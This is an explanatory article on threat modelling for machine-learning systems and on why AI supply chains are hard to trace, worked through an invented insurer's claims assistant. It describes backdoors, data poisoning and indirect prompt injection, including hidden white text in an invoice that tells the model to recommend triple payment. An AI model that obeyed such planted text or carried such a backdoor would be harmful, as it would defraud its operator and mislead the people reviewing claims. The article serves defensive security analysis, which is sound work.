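# Threat modelling for deployed machine-learning systems, and why their supply chains are hard to see

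## What a deployed machine-learning system is made of, and what threat modelling asks

Threat modelling is a structured search for how attacks could harm a system and what to do about them. Microsoft engineers were writing about it by 1999, and software teams still do it largely on paper. They draw the system, ask where an attacker could interfere, and change the design before the product ships. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners, defines the practice as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". Because analysts work from a representation of the system, they are likely to miss whatever it leaves out.

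A machine-learning system is hard to describe in this way. Its behaviour comes from a model, and the model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers learned in training. Nobody can tell from the weights what data went into them. The deployer, the organisation that runs the finished system, usually gets the model from suppliers, along with much of the data, software and hosted services around it. An AI system's supply chain is all the data, models, software, services, hardware and people that go into it before and during its use.

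### How a model comes to be deployed

The example here is a large language model, which produces text. Models that only classify or predict go through a shorter version of the same process. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls models that produce text or images generative AI and the others predictive AI. It notes that different organisations carry out the different steps more often for generative AI than for predictive AI.

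Developers start by gathering text from the web and other sources, often petabytes of it, then remove duplicates, correct errors and filter out unwanted material. They also decide how much weight to give each source. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) gives an illustrative mix of 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Anyone who can change those proportions can alter the model without editing any of the documents.

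In the first and largest round of training, called pre-training, the model learns general patterns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. The result is a foundation model, which many applications can share. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples, chosen for a particular task or to make the model's answers more acceptable. People usually write or label those examples, and they may work for an outside firm.

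The developer then packages the weights as a file. Some formats, such as Python's pickle, allow a file to run arbitrary code on the computer that opens it, while others avoid this. Some developers publish the file on a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where people upload and download models and datasets. A model released this way is called "open-weight". Other developers keep the file and sell access through an API, an interface that lets one program call another over a network.

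Serving means running the model so that it answers requests. A serving system includes software that loads the weights, checks who is calling, spreads requests across several copies of the model and sometimes stores earlier answers for reuse. Filters often screen the model's inputs and outputs.

Deployed systems now commonly add retrieval-augmented generation and tools. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system looks up relevant documents and places them in the model's input along with the user's question. A second model, called an embedding model, turns each passage into a list of numbers (a vector), so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system stores these vectors in a database, converts the question in the same way and retrieves the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. With tools, software around the model reads its output, uses it to fill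 in a command, runs the command and feeds the result back into the model's input. A system that repeats this loop to complete a task is called an agent.

### The layers of the supply chain

*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026) divides all this into five layers. The white paper, from the British innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, draws mainly on a workshop with people from government and industry, and presents the layers as a working taxonomy.

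| Layer | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The physical and embedded systems on which AI runs | A graphics processing unit, the chip that supplies most of the processing power |
| Compute infrastructure | The platforms for developing and running AI at scale | Servers rented from a cloud company |
| AI core | The data, the training algorithm and the model | A set of pre-trained weights |
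| Deployment | Moving a model into live use and managing it there | A model-serving framework |
| Integration and user interfaces | Connections to users and to other software | A plugin that links the model to a business application |

The layers sort components by kind and give little indication of who made each one. A single purchase can also span several layers. A company that calls a hosted model through an API relies on someone else's hardware, infrastructure, data and weights but sees only the interface. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with seven partner agencies, instead divided systems into training data, model, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. The March 2026 revision, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), kept the overall structure and added advice on quarantining and testing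 data before internal use. Listing third-party services separately helps deployers by prompting them to ask which parts are on someone else's machines.

Plexal and the Oxford centre deal with that problem separately, by listing eleven "grey zones" where control or accountability is split or unclear. These include outsourced labelling, pre-trained models, models behind an API, open-source packages and the third-party plugins that agents use.

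### The four questions

Many threat modellers organise their work around four questions, which the consultant Adam Shostack developed between 2006 and 2014:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

An earlier wording of the first question, in an excerpt from Shostack's textbook (Packt's *How To Use This Book*), was "What are you building?" Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, explains both changes. "You" was how a consultant talks, and "building" suggested that a team must analyse the whole product, including finished parts that are hard to change. He would rather a team looked at what it is changing now. This is sensible for teams that wrote the finished parts themselves. It fits a deployer of machine learning less well, because the finished parts include a model that outsiders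 trained, and some of the attacks below happen during that training. For such a team, the older wording, or at least its wider scope, has some merit.

To answer the first question, a team lists its assets and draws the system. An asset is anything in the system worth protecting or attacking. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives examples ranging from credit card data to customer trust, including machine-learning models and their training data. The usual drawing is a data-flow diagram, though Shostack also accepts a whiteboard sketch or another kind of chart. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* lists five elements: processes, which do something to data; data stores, which hold it; external entities, which are people or systems outside the team's direct control; data flows between these; and trust boundaries. A trust boundary marks where data or control passes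 between parties or parts of the system that the team trusts to different degrees. Data that crosses one may need checking before the system uses it.

The second question is about the attacker, meaning any person or group who would deliberately make the system fail, misbehave or reveal secrets. The attacker could be an insider, such as an employee of the operator or a supplier who has access to stored weights and tampers with them. NIST classifies attackers by what they want, what they can control and what they know. They might control some of the training data, the weights, the source code or documents that the model will read. The weakest attackers can only send queries and see the answers. An attacker with full access to a model's design and training data can mount stronger attacks than one who sees only answers, and publishing the weights gives everyone much of that knowledge.

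Teams often work through a checklist of threat types, of which STRIDE is the best known. A team should write down each threat in enough detail for others to use. Microsoft asks teams to state who the attacker is, what must already be true for the attack to work, what the attacker does, and how the attack affects assets and users.

For the third question, the team can reduce a risk, remove it by changing the design, pass it to somebody else or accept it. The fourth question began as a mechanical check that a diagram existed and that someone had found threats and fixed them. Shostack now also wants teams to ask whether the effort was worth it and whether later security tests find fewer problems. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's version of the fourth question asks whether the team did "a good enough job". He considers this wording useful for beginners but less useful in the long run, because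 "good enough" is hard to define.

### The main kinds of attack

Some attacks change the model itself. Poisoning means changing training data or other learned material so that the resulting model misbehaves. NIST calls this data poisoning when the attacker controls some of the training examples, and model poisoning when the attacker controls the weights. Poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, an image classifier might return whatever label the attacker chose when an image contains a small square of white pixels, but classify all other images normally.

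In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters its input, such as an image, a recording or a text, so that the model gets it wrong. The change is often too slight for a person to notice. Researchers have made a road-sign classifier misclassify signs by putting black and white stickers on them.

Two further attacks are forms of theft that an attacker can attempt just by sending queries. In model extraction, the attacker uses the answers to work out a model's design or weights, or to build a copy that performs about as well. In training-data recovery, which NIST calls training data extraction, the attacker finds inputs that make a generative model reproduce material from its training data. If the deployer fine-tuned the model on customer records, that material may be personal.

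Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its operator. It works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. NIST compares this to the flaw behind SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The attacker may be the user. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker instead plants the text in a document or web page, which the system later retrieves in response to an innocent user's request.

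A compromised package is software, usually downloaded from a public registry, into which an attacker has put malicious code. The attack doesn't involve machine learning, but machine-learning systems depend on many packages. In 2022 attackers uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI, the main registry for Python. It imitated a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, and stole data from the computers of people who installed it.

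### An example: the claims assistant

These definitions are easier to apply to a particular system. The system below and the insurer that runs it are invented, but the system's parts are ordinary.

The insurer wants to settle motor claims faster. It downloads an open-weight language model from a model hub and fine-tunes it on several thousand past claims, which a contractor's staff have labelled as payable, doubtful or not payable. The model runs on the insurer's own servers, under a Python serving stack that uses open-source packages. When a claimant uploads a repair invoice, the stack sends the invoice's text to a hosted embedding service, gets back a vector, and stores both in a document index alongside policy wordings and the insurer's claims guidelines. When a claims handler later asks for a recommendation, the stack retrieves the closest passages and adds them to the model's input,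 and the model writes a summary. If the model recommends payment, its output also goes to a tool that drafts the payment. The handler must approve the draft before the insurer pays.

| Part | Where it comes from | An attack that could enter there |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | A developer, by way of a model hub | A backdoor in the weights |
| Fine-tuning data | The insurer's past claims, with the contractor's labels | Poisoning through false labels |
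| Embedding service | An outside provider, through its API | Altered vectors that bring up the wrong documents |
| Document index | The insurer's own documents and claimants' uploads | Indirect prompt injection |
| Python serving stack | Open-source packages from a public registry | A compromised package |
| Payment-drafting tool | The insurer's own developers | False drafts, once an attacker controls the model's output |

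The system's assets are the money the payments system can release, the claimants' personal and financial details, the fine-tuned weights, the labelled data, the document index, and the credentials that let the software call the embedding service and the payment tool. The insurer would also count its customers' trust and its ability to keep handling claims. The outside parties are the claimants, the model's developer, the model hub, the labelling contractor, the embedding provider, and the package registry with the programmers who maintain the packages. A trust boundary separates each of them from the insurer. The diagram should also show a boundary between the model and the payment tool, even though both run on the insurer's machines, because text from a claimant can influence what the model sends to the tool.

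In one threat, described in Microsoft's four parts, the attacker is a dishonest claimant. The precondition is that uploaded documents reach the model's input without any check for hidden instructions. The claimant adds a line of white text on a white background to a repair invoice, instructing the model to recommend paying three times the amount. The consequence is an inflated draft, which a busy handler may approve. The insurer can write this from its own diagram and start on the third question straight away, perhaps by having the payment tool reject any draft above the invoiced sum.

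A backdoor in the downloaded weights is harder to write up. The consequence is simply that claims containing some trigger phrase get paid. But the attacker could be someone at the developer, someone who planted text on a web page that the developer later collected, or someone who altered the file before it reached the hub, and each attack has different preconditions. The insurer's data-flow diagram shows the hub as an external entity, a single box with nothing drawn inside it.

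## Why organisations often cannot say where their models and data came from

To draw anything inside that box, the insurer would have to find out who trained the model, on what data, and who has changed the file since. A component's provenance is the record of where it came from and who has handled it. A model or dataset's lineage is the chain of earlier models or datasets it derives from. Visibility is an organisation's ability to say which components its AI systems contain, who made them and how they have been changed. Most survey respondents report gaps in visibility, but the surveys are poor, and studies of what suppliers publish are better evidence.

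### What the surveys found

Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre asked people about visibility before their workshop on AI supply chains, and several technology companies have asked similar questions. IBM surveyed executives for *The calculus of AI sovereignty* (IBM Institute for Business Value, 2026). *Manifest flags AI readiness gap between execs & AppSec* (Williams, 2026) reports on a survey by the security company Manifest. The software company Harness published its own survey in 2025.

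| Survey | Whom it covered | Result | What the surveyor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre | 18 workshop participants from 13 organisations | 78% had limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain | Innovation services (Plexal); the Oxford centre does research |
| IBM Institute for Business Value | 1,000 senior executives, mostly at large organisations | 9% claimed an excellent understanding of their dependencies on AI vendors, models and infrastructure | Computers, consulting and software for controlling AI systems |
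| Manifest, as Williams reported | Executives and application-security staff; the article gives no numbers | 80% of executives and 40% of security staff thought their organisation prepared for AI supply-chain threats | A platform for software and AI supply-chain security |
| Harness | 500 security practitioners and decision-makers | 62% of practitioners had no way to tell where their organisation used language models | Tools for delivering and securing software |

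Three of the four surveys come from organisations that sell something meant to fix the problem they report. The fourth had 18 respondents, so its figure of 78% represents 14 people. The respondents had all agreed to attend a workshop on AI supply chains, so they were probably more worried about the subject, or better informed, than most of their colleagues.

IBM's sample is much larger, but its question is only loosely about provenance. An executive may know every AI vendor the company pays without knowing what data any of the models were trained on. In its press release, IBM (2026) also restated the 9% figure as 91% of respondents not fully understanding their AI dependencies. That group apparently includes everyone who rated their understanding below excellent.

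Manifest's figures are also hard to interpret because accounts of the survey question differ. Williams describes it as being about supply-chain threats, whereas Enterprise Security Tech's *Manifest Report Reveals AI Readiness Gap Between Executives and AppSec Teams* describes it as being about managing AI risk, which is much broader. The executives and the security staff may also work for different companies. Security staff could be right that executives are overconfident, but the survey can't establish that because it recorded only opinions.

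None of the four surveys checked its answers against an audit of what the organisations were running. All four found that many organisations know less than they would like, but it would be unwise to rely on any of the percentages for more than that.

### Hosted services and secret training data

Customers of a hosted model know only what the provider publishes about it. Plexal and the Oxford centre point out that these customers may have little idea how the provider built, maintains and updates the model. The insurer can't tell from the vectors it receives whether the provider trained the embedding model itself, licensed it from another company or replaced it last week.

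Even an accurate record can go out of date without the deployer doing anything, because hosted models can change their behaviour without a formal release, as IBM's researchers note. The executives they surveyed reported unexpected changes over the previous two years, including discontinued models, worse performance and new terms for handling data. Customers who cannot easily switch have little leverage to make a provider explain more, and 71% of these executives thought it would be difficult to switch their main AI vendor or model.

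Suppliers also have commercial and legal reasons to keep their training data secret. Choosing and mixing data well gives a developer an advantage that rivals could copy. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of how the company had built its dataset, citing competition and safety. A developer that publishes a full list of its sources could also give evidence to people who want to sue it. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, note that American courts have reached different conclusions about when developers may train on copyrighted works without permission. Laws have begun to require some disclosure, but a deployer would need much more than a summary of sources to trace a poisoned document.

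Open-weight developers can keep the same information secret. Publishing the weights lets the insurer run and modify the model, but it doesn't oblige anyone to publish the data.

### What model hubs record

Someone who uploads a model to Hugging Face can attach a model card, a page that describes the model, and fill in fields for its licence, training datasets and the base model it came from. *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on verifying such claims, describes the record of which model was fine-tuned from which as "almost entirely on the honor system". Many uploaders write little. The 1,247,149 cards in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers about two million models, have a median length of 238 words.

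Jewitt and colleagues collected the metadata of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025. Many uploads are experiments that nobody else uses, so the researchers kept only models with at least one "like" and those models' ancestors. They could link 39,942 of these 152,246 models, about 26%, to a training dataset, even counting datasets that only an ancestor had named. They also failed to match almost a fifth of the dataset names they collected to any dataset on the site.

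Models that people download more often have somewhat better records. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The researchers used a tool that compiles the information on a model's page into an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components and related facts. The tool found a declared dataset for 39.35% of the models, a licence for 73.14%, technical limitations for 16.74% and a link to a research paper for 13.50%.

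Those results depend on what the tool could extract. It found a description for nearly every model, but only 211 of the descriptions contained more than placeholder text. It also found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, probably because of a fault in the tool. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a study of 100 model cards, lists intended use as a recurring topic.

*Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports a similar shortage of information in 500 model cards inspected manually. Nearly 68% gave no information about the training data, and about 85% left out the training process. Roughly 32% therefore had some information about data, close to the tool's 39%. The samples differ, so the match may be partly luck, but errors in how the tool reads cards can't explain most of the missing information.

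Popular datasets, too, tend to be more fully documented. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) analysed 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face and found that every suggested section was filled in for 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded datasets, but for only 7.9% of those with no downloads. A deployer is more likely to find complete documentation if it chooses well-known components, although a complete card may still be wrong.

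A model card is sometimes wrong about the model's main selling point. *modelDNA* recounts the case of Reflection-70B, which its promoters presented in September 2024 as a breakthrough in fine-tuning. Outsiders compared its weights with those of other models and found that the claims didn't hold up. Owners can also revise cards after release, and Hugging Face once organised volunteers to propose missing metadata by hand, so the person who names a model's parent may not be the person who trained the model. A deployer that relies on a card should at least keep a copy of the version it read.

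Copyright notices name the rights holder, which gives a deployer another way to find out who made a component. Jewitt and colleagues checked datasets and models whose owners had labelled them with one of three common permissive licences, which allow broad reuse as long as the licence text and notices stay with the work. The licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models. When a dataset had both the licence text and a copyright notice, only 27.59% of the models trained on it kept the notice. Of the applications that used a model with a notice, only 5.75% kept it.

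On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, 74.2% of permissively licensed applications had both the licence text and their own copyright notice. The figure for models on Hugging Face was 3.2%. Programmers have long been in the habit of putting a licence file in every project, but most people who upload models are not. They could close this part of the gap with little effort.

### Fine-tuning, merging and distillation

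The record of a model's origins can disappear even when every developer involved knows where their own starting point came from. Fine-tuning produces new weights, which the developer can upload under a new name. Merging combines the weights of several models, for instance by averaging them, so one file can have several parent models. Distillation trains a model on another model's outputs, and the new model need not contain any of the old one's weights. After each step, the developer decides whether to mention the earlier model. If one developer leaves it out, everyone who builds on the result also loses the record of the models that came before.

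*modelDNA* cites an earlier attempt to map these family relationships, the Model Atlas, which found that over 60% of models on the hub had no documented parent. Filling in missing values required inspecting the largest groups of related models by hand.

The same confusion can arise inside an organisation that deploys a model. Teams often fine-tune with an adapter, a small file of changes that the software applies to a model's existing weights. VentureBeat warns that teams use adapters without version control and may then be unable to tell which version of a model is running. The insurer could know exactly which model it downloaded and still lose track of the changes it has made since.

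Cursor's Composer 2 shows how a commercial product can leave its parent model unmentioned. Cursor sells a code editor with AI built in, and in March 2026 it launched Composer 2 as its own coding model, in an announcement that didn't mention a base model. Soon afterwards, an outside developer posted a model identifier he had found while using the service. It contained the name of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, then confirmed that Composer 2 had started from an open-source base. He said that about a quarter of the computing power spent on the final model had gone into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a Cursor co-founder, called it a mistake not to have mentioned Kimi from the start. Moonshot said that Cursor had used Kimi under an authorised commercial arrangement through the hosting company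 Fireworks AI.

Cursor therefore knew which model it was building on before it began its own training, and could have told customers on the day of the launch. Customers had no reliable way to find out on their own. Kimi's weights were public, but Composer 2's weren't, so nobody outside Cursor could compare the two. A customer with a rule about which countries its models may come from would have had to decide whether to use Composer 2 without knowing where its base model came from. A security team would not have known that published tests of Kimi might be relevant to the tool its programmers were using. Cursor's admission identified the base model but didn't reveal what data Moonshot had used to train it.

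### Datasets made from other datasets

Training datasets are also often built from earlier datasets. Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, started with 83 widely used text datasets for post-training, the further training that follows pre-training. They had language-model agents read each dataset's documentation and related papers, blogs and code repositories to identify the datasets used to build it. The agents then repeated the search for each source and passed doubtful cases to human experts. The search reached 430 datasets with 971 links between them. Mathematics datasets had an average depth of 2.92 in the resulting graph, so a developer who checks only the immediate sources would miss much of their ancestry.

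Some of the inherited material was unintended. The dataset Caco-1.3M contained 37.95% of the problems in Omni-Math, a set of mathematics problems for testing models. The problems had come in indirectly, through other sources. A model trained on Caco-1.3M would have seen many of the answers before the test. Another dataset, open-instruct-v1, had a duplication rate of 46.48% because it included the same material by more than one route.

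Li and colleagues counted test questions and duplicates and did not look for attacks. But a poisoned example could travel by the same routes, and a developer three steps away would have no particular reason to look for it. The agents worked from documentation, so they would also miss any source that nobody had written down.

*RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) covers datasets for training in which a program can check whether the model's answer is correct. It traces the datasets it collected to five core sources, and describes the tracing as labour-intensive. Later datasets had reused much of the content of two of those sources without explicitly crediting them.

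Plexal and the Oxford centre warn that outsourcing data labelling can also obscure where data came from, and that errors become hard to trace once a model has learned from them. The insurer's contractor might pass some of the claims to freelancers or have a language model suggest the labels, and the spreadsheet the insurer receives would look the same.

The best-known failure of this kind involved LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to images with their captions, which the German non-profit LAION released in March 2022. LAION had selected the links automatically from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers training on the dataset downloaded the images from the links, and Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, was trained on parts of it.

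In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 3,226 entries in LAION's dataset that he suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations had by then confirmed about 1,000 of them. Thiel had started with entries that LAION's software rated as very likely to be unsafe, then used a matching service called PhotoDNA to have the images compared with a database of known abuse material. Many of the links no longer worked, so the true number was probably higher. LAION took the dataset offline and in August 2024 released a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed.

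LAION could have arranged such a check before the release. PhotoDNA had existed for more than a decade, although LAION would have needed a partner with access to it. LAION also had reason to check, because in October 2021 Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe had reported pornography and images of rape in LAION-400M, an earlier dataset built in much the same way. Model developers could also have had a qualified organisation check the images once they had downloaded them.

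Deployers of Stable Diffusion were in a weaker position, even though its documentation was better than most and its model card listed LAION as the source of the training data. The dataset's name revealed little about its five billion images, and searching them for illegal ones is itself legally risky. Better disclosure would have solved the Composer 2 problem at once, but the LAION-5B problem also required someone to examine the data.

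### Gaps inside the organisation

Some of the gap arises on the deployer's side. A deployer can acquire AI without deciding to, because vendors add it to products it already has. Suppose the insurer bought its document-management software five years ago, and an update now adds a button that summarises a file by sending it to a hosted model. The purchasing team reviewed the product before the feature existed, and nobody has a reason to review it again.

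There is little direct evidence of how often updates add AI to existing software. Williams says organisations have limited visibility into the AI inside vendors' software. Harness, itself a vendor, reports that 61% of new enterprise applications are being designed with AI components in mind. Neither source counts updates that add AI to older applications.

Staff also adopt tools without approval, a practice that security teams call shadow AI. Plexal and the Oxford centre attribute it partly to employees who bypass security policies to work faster, and note that a team can easily start an experiment without any controls. In Manifest's survey, 63% of respondents acknowledged shadow AI in their organisation. That could mean anything from one employee pasting a letter into a chatbot to a whole department running its own model, so the figure is a poor guide to the scale. The difference matters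 to a threat modeller because the chatbot may leak one letter, while the department's model may be feeding decisions that do not appear on any diagram.

The remaining problem is that nobody is responsible for keeping the list of components. At the insurer, data scientists chose the language model, the purchasing team signed the contract for embeddings, and programmers selected the Python packages. Each group knows something about its own part. If a researcher announced that a model contained a backdoor, the security team would have to ask all three groups whether the insurer used it, and might not know whom to ask about a model built into another company's product.

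Williams reports that 42.4% of the teams in Manifest's survey handled AI separately from their ordinary software governance, and that ownership was often fragmented. IBM's researchers similarly found that organisational fragmentation ranked first among the reasons companies had several AI vendors, and that a deliberate decision to spread risk ranked last. Most of these companies had apparently accumulated vendors one department at a time.

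VentureBeat points out that some software downloads a model's weights only when it starts running, so a list of components that programmers make when they build the software can miss them. A deployer can begin to close this part of the gap without any supplier's help. VentureBeat suggests starting with a spreadsheet that records each model's name, owner, source and location, the sensitivity of the data it handles, and when someone last checked the entry.

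## The case for extending ordinary software threat modelling

Once the insurer has a list like that, it can add each model and dataset to the diagram its programmers already keep. Some security engineers think this is most of what threat modelling for AI requires. They argue that an AI system is software, so a team should threat-model it like any other software.

In August 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an early official argument for securing AI like other software. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring wrote that "AI is a type of software system". Their post is about secure design in general, but the reasoning also applies to threat modelling. They accept that AI has some problems of its own, such as evasion attacks, but think these matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure,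 because an attacker can also change a model's output by compromising the underlying system. In October 2023, CISA (2023) and its partners, including the NSA and the FBI, extended their secure-by-design guidance to companies that make AI systems and models.

The argument is strong in the insurer's case. A thief who has stolen the credentials for the payment tool, or found an unpatched flaw in the serving stack, does not need to poison a model. A team that spent a month studying backdoors while those credentials sat in a shared folder would have its priorities wrong.

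Extending a familiar method also takes less effort than adopting a new one. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, describes a process for engineers with only a little security expertise, in which teams could handle threats like any other bug. A separate AI review might also miss the places where the model meets ordinary software. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* reports that, in many teams' experience, failures occur more often where components join than at visible boundaries, though it gives no figures.

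Microsoft still holds a modified form of this view. In *Complete AI threat modeling*, the company describes a practice that "extends traditional security practices" to cover unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to instructions and the use of tools. *AI Risk Assessment via Threat Modelling*, a practitioner's post, applies the usual questions to a diagram that includes training data, the model, the retraining pipeline and outside suppliers. Sophos' *Unravelling the Attack Surface of AI Systems* uses STRIDE to describe how attackers could reach an AI system.

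### STRIDE, step by step

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg introduced STRIDE at Microsoft. The name combines the initials of six types of threat. *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007) pairs each type with the security property it breaks.

| Threat type | What the attacker does | Property it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Impersonates a person, program or website | Authenticity |
| Tampering | Modifies data or code | Integrity |
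| Repudiation | Denies having done something | Non-repudiation, the ability to show who did what |
| Information disclosure | Exposes information to people with no right to see it | Confidentiality |
| Denial of service | Stops or slows a service for its users | Availability |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains abilities without authorisation | Authorisation |

The team begins with a data-flow diagram. Microsoft's diagrams usually had between 10 and 150 elements. In the insurer's diagram, the weights, the labelled claims and the document index are data stores. The running model, the serving stack and the payment tool are processes, and the outside parties are external entities. The team then marks the trust boundaries.

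Next, the team checks each element against the threat types that tend to affect elements of its kind. In the usual mapping, all six types apply to processes, while only spoofing and repudiation apply to external entities. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data flows and data stores, and repudiation also applies to stores that hold logs. Shostack says the method grew out of an unpublished analysis of past security flaws, and he doesn't claim that the list suits everybody. The list reflects the flaws for which Microsoft issued updates, and in 2008 few of those can have involved machine learning.

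The number of checks grows quickly. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. The system has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities, which would give 166 combinations to consider under this mapping. An analyst can dismiss many of them immediately. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* derives at least 18 threats from a tiny diagram and describes many or most of them as not meaningful.

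The team then ranks the remaining threats. Microsoft once used DREAD, which scores a threat on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Shostack objected that it added numbers "without defining their scales", so a judgement could be mistaken for a calculation. Some teams use a bug bar, a table of criteria for each level of severity. Others use CVSS, a standard scoring system for software flaws, as *LLM in the Middle* (2025) does for language-model systems.

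Microsoft now advises teams to set priorities by impact and to use likelihood only in choosing a response, because behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global service. At a thousand claims a day, the insurer would see such behaviour only about once in three years, but it should still rank by impact because attackers can trigger the behaviour deliberately. For example, a fraud ring could put a backdoor's trigger phrase in every claim it files, even if the phrase never appears in an honest claim.

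The last step is to choose a response to each threat. Shostack ranks four options, from most to least preferred: redesign the system, apply a standard defence such as access control, devise a new defence (with caution), or accept the risk under company policy.

### STRIDE applied to the claims assistant

The table groups threats by the part of the system they concern. A strict analysis by element would move a few of them. For example, the lookalike download would go under the model hub.

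| Part | Threat type | What could happen | Impact | Response | Machine-learning knowledge needed to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | Spoofing | The insurer downloads a lookalike model from an account that imitates the developer's | High | Fix the exact account and version in the download script | None |
| Downloaded weights | Tampering | Someone plants a backdoor before the file reaches the hub | High | Keep a handler's approval for every payment | Weights can contain hidden behaviour |
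| Downloaded weights | Elevation of privilege | The file runs malicious code when the serving stack opens it | High | Accept only formats that cannot run code | Some model formats can run code |
| Labelled data | Tampering | A contractor's employee marks fraudulent claims as payable | High | Have a second person relabel a sample | None to find it, some to judge the harm |
| Fine-tuned weights | Information disclosure | The model reproduces a past claimant's details | Medium | Remove personal details before fine-tuning | Models can repeat their training data |
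| Embedding service | Information disclosure | The provider's staff read claimants' invoices | High | Remove names and account numbers before sending text | None |
| Embedding service | Denial of service | An outage stops the assistant from finding documents | Medium | Keep a keyword search as a fallback | None |
| Document index | Elevation of privilege | Hidden text in an invoice makes the model recommend an inflated payment | High | Reject drafts above the invoiced sum | Models can follow text in documents as instructions |
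| Payment tool | Spoofing | Another program poses as the assistant and drafts payments | High | Make every caller authenticate | None |
| Payment tool | Repudiation | A handler denies having approved a draft | Medium | Log each approval with the handler's identity | None |

An analyst who had never heard of a backdoor could find six of these ten threats by working through the checklist. They would ask whether a download is genuine, who can edit the labels and who can call the payment tool.

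The backdoor is harder to identify with the checklist. The checklist prompts the analyst to consider tampering with the weights, but an analyst who thinks of weights as an ordinary file will probably picture an intruder replacing the stored copy, restrict write access and move on. The word "tampering" doesn't suggest that the file may have been altered before it arrived and may still do well in tests.

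Hidden text in an invoice is even easier to overlook. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012) defines tampering as "the unauthorized ability to change something", and claimants are authorised to upload invoices. An analyst who checks the document index as a data store may therefore find nothing wrong with it. The analyst can identify the threat, as elevation of privilege, when examining the model, but only if they know that a model can follow instructions in a document.

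Recognising the risk of leakage from the fine-tuned model likewise depends on knowing that models can repeat their training data. Lai and Spring suggest restricting access to a model as tightly as access to the data that trained it, which would help even an analyst who didn't know this. The risk from the file that runs code is easier to recognise, because experienced programmers will have met similar files in other software.

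Teams that publish STRIDE analyses of AI systems often rely on other sources to identify threats to the model itself. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) applies STRIDE to five parts of a system that connects a language model to tools, but bases the threats to the model on a published list of ten risks. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a healthcare case study, uses the same list and a catalogue of attacks.

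Marchal, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) reached a similar view in *Security Threat Modeling for AI-Based System Architecture*, a review for an EU research project. They thought general methods could be adapted to machine-learning systems but had little practical value without experienced security experts, most of whom did not yet know the attacks on such systems. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024) reports that none of the popular threat-modelling tools, including Microsoft's, focused on AI.

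### Microsoft's additions for machine learning

Microsoft had started to write some of this knowledge down in 2019. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) supplements the company's ordinary method with questions that security engineers and data scientists can discuss together, since few people have both sets of skills. Microsoft's current guidance on AI threat modelling still links to it.

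Marshall and colleagues tell teams to assume that an attacker has compromised both the training data and its provider. In one of their examples, a company trains models on oil-futures data from a well-known website, and an attacker breaks into the site and changes the figures. The company could train on false data even if its connection to the site were perfectly secure. The diagram should therefore include training data and the systems that host it, and the team should ask how it would notice poisoning and recover from it. The insurer could prepare by keeping each earlier version of its fine-tuned weights, along with a record of the claims and labels used to produce it.

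They also ask whether a team that found a problem in its data could trace it to the point where it entered the dataset. The insurer could do this for labels if the contractor recorded who assigned each one, but not for the text the model's developer trained on.

Suppliers are part of the attack surface too. Teams should list every outside dependency, including data providers and ready-made models, and explain why they use it and how they check that it is trustworthy. To guard against backdoors, Marshall and colleagues recommend training sensitive models in-house. An insurer can't realistically pre-train a large language model, but it could bring the labelling in-house.

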